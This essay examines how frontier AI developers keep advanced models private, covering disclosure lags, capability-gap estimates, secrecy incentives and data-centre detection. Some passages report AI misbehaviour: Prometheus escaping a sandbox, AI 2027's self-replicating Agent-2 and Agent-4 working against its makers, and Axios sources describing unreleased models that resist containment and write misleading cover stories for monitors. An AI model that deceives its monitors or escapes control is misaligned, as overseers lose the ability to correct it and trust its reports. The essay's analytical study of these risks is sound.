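# Private testing and delayed disclosure of a first advanced AI system

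## What does it mean to build a first advanced AI in secret?

The companies that build the strongest AI systems usually have each new one for some time before anyone else can use it. They train it, test it and have their own staff use it, then decide whether to sell it. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them or what leaks. This period would matter a great deal for the first system able to match the best human experts, because its developer could use it to earn money, gain influence or build a stronger system without anyone outside knowing it existed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at the two companies already fear that models being held back are too dangerous to release.

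### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. During training, software adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and finish tasks. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Next the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. A weak result may only mean that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the use of tools, prompts, extra training and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

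Internal deployment, in which people inside the company use the system for real work, comes after that or alongside it. Release gives people outside the company access. Sometimes this is a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and runs a check before each step. Before release, the model is a private system, which means that people outside the company can't use it, even if they have heard of it.

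In practice these steps overlap. Anthropic's own staff used its model Claude Mythos Preview widely while the company was still developing it, after a 24-hour window of safety testing. Anthropic also published detailed test results for the model before releasing it. Both facts come from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

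Disclosure means telling people outside the developer that a system exists, what it can do or what risks it poses, whether or not they get access to it. It can come at any point in this sequence: during training, before release (as with Mythos Preview), or long afterwards. The disclosure lag is the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and the public learning of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) collects some early cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist in 2023 that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

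### Five things to withhold

A developer building a first advanced AI system can keep five different things secret, so the word alone is imprecise. They are the system's existence, its capabilities, what the developer has learned about its risks, access to the running system, and its weights. Developers normally report risk findings in a system card, a document that sets out a model's test results and risks. They may add a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

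The five are not completely independent, because publishing a system's weights also gives people access to it, and people who do not know the system exists will not read its system card. Most other combinations are possible, as three invented companies show.

Company A finishes a model in March, uses it to design the next one, and tells nobody outside the company. Company B finishes a similar model and publishes 200 pages about it, including the finding that it can break into well-defended networks. B declines to sell the model and gives access only to forty security firms and a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's safety claims. Company C posts its model's weights for anyone to download, along with a page of flattering scores, but leaves out an internal test in which the model gave real help with a pathogen.

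| | Existence | Capabilities | Risk findings | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Company B | public | public | public | a few outsiders | withheld |
| Company C | public | partly public | withheld | public | public |

C looks like the most open of the three, but it is the only one that has given the public something hazardous without a warning. B has not released its model, but it is keeping little secret.

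It also matters who the developer keeps each thing from. A company might brief a government but not its customers, or tell its board less than it tells its engineers.

### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, wrote the best-known story about a Company A. It opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Nautilus also published it as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, the chief executive of a technology company has picked a group of researchers, the Omega Team, to build general AI. Their colleagues think they are dreamers who are decades from success, and the Omegas encourage this belief.

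Their system, Prometheus, is poor at many things, including social skills, but the team has pushed it hard to excel at programming AI systems. They are betting on an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. They launch Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, while their families think they are on a corporate retreat. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by two in the afternoon version 5.0 is far beyond what their benchmarks led them to expect.

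The Omegas do not know what goals Prometheus will end up with, so they isolate it. The main cluster has a stored copy of much of the web but no internet connection, and its only output is messages and documents sent to a computer the team controls. Programs that Prometheus writes for outside use run in a stripped-down simulated computer, nicknamed Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, the box takes in one audio file, puts out one text document, then erases its memory and reinstalls the program. The team gives up the income it could have earned from computer games, because a game needs full use of the player's machine and could not run in such a box.

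The Omegas instead sell what Prometheus produces. It first does small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for such work, under thousands of invented names, and the team caps its earnings at about a million dollars a day to avoid notice. Prometheus then makes films, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months. The team keeps to animation at first because live action would prompt questions about who the actors were. Later Prometheus writes research reports, which the team gives to hired engineers as the work of colleagues at other sites. News channels and political candidates follow, and finally something close to a world government.

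The Omegas withhold all five things from nearly everyone, including most of their own company. But silence stops being enough quite early, when people start to guess that strong AI is behind the films. The team responds with a disinformation campaign that uses real screenwriters as decoys and fake suppliers in places like Yakutsk. A developer can keep a system private by restricting access to it, but the Omegas use theirs on the world at such a scale that hiding it requires lying, and more lies as the business grows. Tegmark also doesn't present the box as a lasting solution. According to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, he insists that Prometheus would escape sooner or later.

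### AI 2027

Hardly anyone suspects the Omegas, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a company that pulls away from the public even though everyone is watching it. The month-by-month scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its dates are its least certain part. When the team published it, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed, and that a detailed story can be worth telling even if it is unlikely.

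The fictional company OpenBrain sells its early models as any other developer would. Then the models get good at AI research. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to focus on its own research. Full knowledge of Agent-2 is limited to the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies inside the company, and in February China steals the model's weights.

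Agent-3 arrives in March and codes better than any human. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment, so it doesn't tell the institute about Agent-3. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than the model its own staff use. The public learns of Agent-4, the next system, only in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that the model is working against its makers.

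OpenBrain needs far fewer cover stories than the Omegas do. Everybody knows that the company exists and what it is trying to build, so it mainly has to stay quiet about its newest model. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in a footnote that OpenBrain's models are best at AI research, so the public's picture of the frontier falls further behind.

The progress hidden from the public is roughly the disclosure lag multiplied by the speed-up in research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and *AI 2027*'s lead author, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the lag is typically three to nine months. At ordinary speed, a six-month lag hides six months of progress. In June 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, overall progress is about five times faster, so the same lag would hide two and a half years' worth. By September, OpenBrain makes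 a year of algorithmic progress every week. The public hears of Agent-4 within about a month, a shorter lag than for Agent-3, but in that month the company makes roughly four years of algorithmic progress.

The multipliers for how much AI speeds up research are guesses. If the speedup is small, the lag is an ordinary one, and much of the scenario's reason for alarm about secrecy disappears.

### What would count as the first?

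Kokotajlo defines AGI as a system "at least as good as the best human X'ers" for every cognitive task, skill or job X, so a single weakness is enough to disqualify a system. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI less strictly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades systems on a scale of five levels. A developer's system could meet one of these standards years before it met another, so which system was "first" would depend on the standard used.

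This question stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Some OpenAI executives seemed to place AGI in the future. They put the company 80% of the way there and expected an internal AGI system before the end of 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese trade-press report.

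Astra's scores could support either side. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a commentary on what it would take for AGI to have truly arrived, reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test and 41.4% on a test of office workflows. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

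A promise to announce "AGI" therefore does little to prevent secrecy, because a developer could have a system that would alarm almost anyone and still deny, in good faith, that it qualifies. Both stories centre on such a system. On its first Friday afternoon, Prometheus cannot make a watchable film, so it doesn't meet Kokotajlo's definition, yet the takeover is already under way. Agent-3 codes better than any human, but is still worse than the best researchers at judging which experiments to run. In both stories, the first ability that matters is skill at AI research, which a developer can measure without deciding what AGI means.

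### Two meanings of internal deployment

OpenBrain kept London uninformed through its choice of what "deployment" meant. Real researchers disagree about the related term "internal deployment". Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure.

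Charnock's definition covers a model that a company sells to the public and also uses to write the training code for its successor, but Stix's does not. If a company keeps a model internal and uses it only to answer staff questions about holiday pay, Stix's definition covers it and Charnock's does not.

Charnock and colleagues argue that most concerns about a model used inside a company are the same whether or not customers can use it too. For example, a flaw that spoils the code for training its successor does so in either case. They call models used only inside the company "unreleased models" and grant that these pose a separate problem, since outsiders will struggle to judge what such a model can do, or what a thief could do with it. Stix and colleagues centre their case on this problem. They suspect that a system customers will never use may get less testing, weaker safeguards and wider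 permissions inside the company, though they say this is speculation because so little evidence is public.

Charnock's version seems to fit the runaway research in *AI 2027* better, and Stix's the secrecy. The simplest fix is to use separate terms, "private system" for a model that outsiders cannot use and "internal deployment" for using a model to do real work inside the company, whether or not outsiders can buy it.

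A developer can release one version of a model and keep another private. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and they do not offer these to the public. A company could tell its customers that they have the same model as its engineers without mentioning that the engineers' version never refuses a request.

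## How far do private systems already run ahead of public ones?

Outsiders mostly have to work out the gap between private and public systems from dates. For a handful of models, the developer or an early tester has said when the model was already working inside the company, and outsiders can compare that date with the public announcement.

### Seven models with two dates

| Model | Working inside the company by | Public told | Disclosure lag | Release |
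|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | 14 March 2023 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | September 2024 | about 10 months | September 2024 |
| Mathematics olympiad model (OpenAI) | mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | at least a few days | none at the time |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | at least 4 weeks | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | selected partners only |
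| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | early August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | at least a few days | 3 September 2026 |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | at least a month | none planned |

GPT-4 finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, in August 2022. OpenAI's announcement the following March, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, mentioned six months spent "iteratively aligning" the model. The table's figure of seven months is counted from the end of pretraining and comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post by Buck on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research. According to the post, an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, existed by November 2023 and was known as Q*. OpenAI released o1 ten months later.

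OpenAI instead disclosed its olympiad model's ability before the public could use it. Days after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

The GPT-5 row is based on outside testers' access to the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access four weeks before release, according to miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research for the list and a human spot-checked it, so it is weaker evidence than a developer's own statement.

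The other three rows are from 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the dates for Mythos Preview. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which described test results from "the past few days", the day after it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It released Astra four weeks later, on the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

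Anthropic revealed Model 2, which has no product name, in a risk report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently stronger than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top model. Anthropic's staff use both "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July, so Model 2 was presumably in use by then, a month before anyone outside the company read about it.

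The first dates mark different kinds of events: the end of pretraining for GPT-4, the start of wide internal use for Mythos Preview, and a set of test results for Astra. A model can have an ability for weeks before anyone tests for it, so most of these lags are minimum estimates.

Even so, the public now seems to hear about new models sooner, though it may never get to use some of them. With GPT-4 and o1, the public learned what the model could do on the day it got access. In the three cases from 2026, the developer described the model before the public could use it, and in two of them general access had not followed and was not planned at the time.

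### Estimates of the usual lag

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, guessed that the disclosure lag is typically three to nine months, but he gave no calculation. GPT-4's lag is within that range and o1's is just outside it. The lags in the later rows are all under three months, but they are minimums, so they can't disprove his guess.

Buck's newer figure of two and a half months measures something different, namely how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him, for making AI go well, as a job inside a frontier company. It covers everything an employee learns, including how the company trains models to behave and how it reacts to evidence of misbehaviour, and he values that kind of knowledge more than early news of capabilities. The figure would be larger for an ordinary member of the public, because Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of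 gossip. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he did not run a proper survey and says he would like someone to.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared public open and closed models. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI acknowledges that companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, and that when they do, the true gap is wider than the measured one. If the best private system is three months ahead of the best public one, someone who relies on downloadable models is about seven months behind the frontier.

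### From months to a capability gap

A lag in months doesn't say how much better the private system is. That depends on how fast the ability in question is improving. Suppose some measured ability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it stands at 2^(*t*/*d*) times its starting level. If the public sees only what insiders had *L* months ago, the public's level is 2^((*t*−*L*)/*d*), and dividing the first by the second gives the insiders' lead:

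lead = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If public systems lag private ones by six months and an ability doubles every six months, insiders are ahead by a factor of 2. If the ability doubles every three months, the same lag puts them ahead by a factor of 4.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a real value of *d* for the ability to choose good AI experiments, which would matter a great deal to a secret project. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a second model writes all the code and runs it, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. For each of eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data, the tested model gets 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The second model is the same in every run, so differences in coding skill should not affect the comparison.

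Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. If that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model reaches the same score in 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Until December 2025, the multiplier of the best public models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed less than half the computing time the experts did.

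With 3.0 in the formula, Kokotajlo's lag of three to nine months gives a lead of 2 to 8 times. A six-month lag gives a lead of 4 times, so the insiders' model would reach the same result with a quarter of the chip time. Given the confidence interval alone, that lead could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 11.5 times.

The same runs also support a much smaller estimate of the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model's final result, regardless of how much of its computing time it had used, and found that this score doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate, a six-month lag corresponds to a 1.3-fold difference in score.

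| Lag | Lead in computing efficiency (*d* = 3.0) | Lead in final score (*d* = 14.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 months | 8.0 | 1.5 |

Which column matters depends on who is asking. A company racing to build the next model with a fixed stock of chips would care about efficiency, because a model that needs a quarter of the chip time can run four times as many rounds of experiments. The second column is more relevant to an outsider worried about what the private system can do at its best.

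The 3.0 may not carry over to real research, which rarely offers the quick, clean scores that these small tasks do. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on. In a sample of 540 final submissions by models, none contained a component new to the literature, so progress so far has come from better tuning and recombination of known methods, and it could slow down when those options run out.

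The formula also assumes that private models are on the same curve as public ones, just further along. If a company's private models are speeding up its research, its curve is steeper, and the formula underestimates its lead.

Some measures of AI ability rise by a steady amount each year instead of doubling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A six-month lag therefore equals 7 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

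Anthropic published scores for Model 2, which allow a rough check on all this. On the company's own version of the Epoch index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi converts to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not try to round out its general skills. That would fit the pattern in TasteVal, where the lead looks small on one measure and large on another. But Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview on the researcher test, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

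A release does not close the gap either. OpenAI paused some training runs over the summer after a security incident. On 28 August, six days before Astra came out, it restarted a large run that it had held back while it tightened security. The runs it had held back longest were for future versions of Astra.

### What insiders told Axios

The boldest recent claim about the size of the gap comes from Mills's report for Axios on 24 November 2026 about staff fears over unreleased models, and it includes no figures. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released. According to Mills, these models have advanced quickly in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research, and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.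 Mills also reported that researchers have seen some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Some sources think the control problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the two companies are also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

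In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that stronger models exist. OpenAI said it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

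The description "far more powerful" comes without a model name, a score or a date, so it can't go in the table. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources, and part of what they said is visible from outside, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There seems to be good evidence that a substantial gap exists, but not for how large it is. Mills also reports that the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field.

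### Systems that nobody announced

The table cannot include a model that a company trained and used but never disclosed, because that model has no disclosure date. Announced models therefore give too short an estimate of the usual lag, because the longest delays are missing. Hospital waiting times would be underestimated in the same way if they were calculated only from patients who had already seen a doctor.

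Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 is one of them. Most of these are probably unremarkable experiments. But Model 2 was good enough for heavy use, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic chose to describe it. There is no public information on how many others were as good.

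METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the widest outside review so far, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house. METR examined whether AI agents could start running inside a company without permission, and it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Participants could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could also redact non-public facts about themselves.

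### How competition shortens the lag

The recent figures come from a period of intense competition. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, found that flagship releases across the major developers came an average of 38 days apart in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. These intervals show how quickly a company that waits will find a rival's newer model on the market. They don't prove that lags between development and release are shrinking, because a company could release a new model every week even if each one were six months old.

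Buck thinks this pressure is the main reason that companies now release models soon after training and testing them. In his view, OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months when it had a clear lead, but probably could not do so today. He expects the pressure to ease if one company pulls well ahead, for instance because its AI systems are speeding up its own research. That company could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones. The short delays of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how long the developer of a first advanced AI system would wait, since that developer might have no close rival.

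Faster research would also shorten the doubling time. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI advances faster than society can understand and react. In the formula, if the lag grows from six months to twelve and the doubling time *d* falls from 3 months to 1.5, the insiders' lead rises from 4 to 256. These inputs are invented, and a real ability might not keep doubling for that long, but they show how sharply the lead grows when the lag lengthens and the doubling time shortens together.

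## Why would a developer stay silent, and could it?

A developer well ahead of its rivals could wait much longer than today's companies do before telling anyone, if it wanted to and could keep the system secret.

### Reasons for silence

A rival that hears of a breakthrough can put more money and chips into the same approach, and just knowing that it works saves the rival many failed experiments. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects the leaders of an AGI project to worry that competitors will race harder to catch up. He also expects them to fear a public backlash and, privately, being shut down or slowed down.

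A company might also fear that its own government will take over the system. Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the White House anyway, even if its leaders had the worst intentions. A president who first learns of the project from an employee raising the alarm may shut it down. He is more likely to see that employee as a traitor if the company has already briefed him and asked for help keeping the technology out of Chinese hands. This reasoning applies better to a company on good terms with the president than to one already fighting him.

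A developer might also stay silent for fear of theft. Anyone who stole the weights of a system that does AI research could use it to catch up quickly, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that guarding weights against foreign states would take unprecedented security. This is a reason to secure the weights, but only a weak reason to hide that the system exists, since an announcement adds to the risk of theft mainly by telling thieves where to look. A developer can disclose a system without releasing its weights, as Anthropic did when it published detailed test results for Mythos Preview.

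### Reasons to announce

A developer with enormous chip bills needs money from customers, who pay only for what they can use. Investors look at users and sales. Skilled researchers can earn a good salary almost anywhere in the industry, so a famous product helps a developer hire them. Researchers also want credit, which is presumably part of why OpenAI announced its olympiad result so quickly.

But a developer can get much of this without revealing its best system. It can sell an older model, raise money on those sales, and publish a theorem while saying little about the system that proved it.

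### When research pays better than customers

A leading AI company doesn't have enough chips for everything it wants to do, so using them to serve customers leaves less computing time for research.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month from the chips that serve its customers, and expects its next model to bring in an extra $3 billion a month. While humans do the research, moving those chips to research for a month might bring the next model forward by only three days, because the staff can't think up and interpret experiments any faster. Three days are worth $0.3 billion, so the company should keep serving customers. Once AI systems do the research, the same chips run both the researchers and their experiments. If using the chips for research for a month then brings the next model forward by a month, the move is worth $3 billion and costs $1 billion.

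The figures are invented, and the $3 billion is the easiest to dispute. If cheap models can do most of the work that expensive ones do, a better model earns little extra. Competitors that follow closely and copy also push prices down, and extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns in many jobs. But a company that believes it is months from a decisive lead won't value its next model by subscription income alone.

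The arithmetic gives a company a reason to serve fewer customers, or to serve them with weaker models, and a less direct reason to stay silent. The company has less need to impress customers and recruits, while its system has become more tempting to steal and more alarming to the public. It could still announce the system, but it would give up less by staying silent.

### The Manhattan Project

People who discuss secret AI projects usually compare them with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley had talked about a similar project for superintelligence for years before a manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the idea mainstream in June 2024. The paper, which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, concludes that such a project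 would be hard to set up and to secure.

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that the original Manhattan Project grew from little more than theory in late 1942 to 125,310 employees at its peak 22 months later. Turnover was high, and he estimates that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, worked on it before the war ended. Only project officials and top scientists knew its true purpose, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* One man asked at his job interview what he would be working on and learned only that it was secret.

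Congress funded the atomic bomb, though most members didn't know it. At first the War Department used money that Congress had granted for other purposes. In 1944 it needed more, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the scientist Vannevar Bush privately asked a few congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill and discourage questions. The bill listed the money under "expediting production", and only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. This account comes from the reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She searched the floor debate records and found nobody who had asked about the item.

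But a project of that size attracts attention. In a February memo, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Members had heard from constituents about the 120,000 workers, the mystery and the rumours of waste. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plant in Washington state. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who hunted for government waste, was now threatening an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy the congressman for now.

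Information also got out by accident. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet.

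The serious losses of secrets went unnoticed. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had begun spying for the Soviet Union in Britain before he came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with a British team. According to *Spies*, an archived web history, he worked on the bomb's implosion mechanism and gave sketches of the weapon to a courier. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on secrets. Declassified files revealed a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. The first three made possible the Soviet Union's successful test of a device similar to the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949, according to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025).

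Those in charge of the atomic bomb project thought they had prevented serious leaks. According to the project's internal history, written in 1944, prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

### Foreign intelligence

A government gains less by keeping an AI project secret if foreign spies will find out anyway. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese leadership to learn of a secret AGI project whether or not the American public does, and he points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

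This objection to secrecy holds only if officials realise that the secret is out, and in 1944 they didn't. A government could withhold information from its own public for years to protect a secret that its main adversary already had.

It is unclear whether AI makes such a project easier to spy on. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and may weaken the security of electronic communications, but will fill the world with disinformation and noise. Human agents would then matter more. A project with very few human staff gives spies fewer people to recruit, though each of them knows more.

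### How many people must know?

The standard doubt about secret AI projects is that too many employees would know. A simple model shows the force of this. Suppose that *n* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of revealing it in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that it survives *t* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

With *p* at 0.1%, a secret known to 1,000 people has about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting six months. If only 50 people know, the chance is about 3 in 4.

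If AI systems do most of the research, a small group of people could direct work that now takes hundreds, so fewer people would know about it. The AI systems don't change jobs or meet reporters, and the company can read what they write. Staff objections have exposed secret work before, as with Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that leaked in 2018. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than those did. He predicts that only a few teams, plus leadership and security staff, would know what the newest systems can do.

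The number of people who know the secret might not fall so far. The people who run the data centres, pay the bills and sit on the board would learn at least part of it. Researchers would also notice if they had little left to do while the company's computing budget kept growing. And the argument relies on the AI systems doing the work to keep the secret, which is odd when insiders say that the strongest unreleased models are hard to contain or control.

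The model is also too simple, because *p* depends on the setting. The Manhattan Project's official history attributed its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and a private company in peacetime can't expect the same from its engineers. A secret can also survive a leak. The bomb project had more than 1,500 leak cases, but few listeners understood what they had heard.

### Customer data

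An advanced system might need to learn from millions of customer conversations, in which case its developer would have to release it to finish building it. Kokotajlo mentions this in a footnote as one way his prediction of secrecy could fail. He expects secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrives within the next few years.

A developer can collect customer data through a weaker public model and use it to train a private one. For AI research, it may hardly need customers, because experiments yield measurable results and its engineers can give feedback on the rest. Anthropic already generates data with its unreleased Model 2.

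The objection is stronger for work outside the laboratory. A system meant to run hospitals or negotiate contracts would probably need practice on real cases, which would expose it to many more people. But the system that matters most in an intelligence explosion is the one good at AI research.

### What satellites can see

The largest AI data centres are too big to go unnoticed. Epoch AI reports that the computing equipment alone at Colossus 2, in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts (MW). The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

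Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how researchers find such places and estimate what they hold. News, company announcements and satellite images supply the candidates. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans, which gives an estimate of how much heat the site can remove:

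power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing that power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate from seven cooling towers was 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The method is usually less precise, and about 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

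The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found that images can also correct what companies announce.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in ordinary sites that nobody has catalogued yet.

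*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100 chips. That estimate rests on one study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if it were deliberately hidden, though they consider the upper end difficult.

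Sales records offer a second check. Researchers have identified which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) says that even a classified government programme has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

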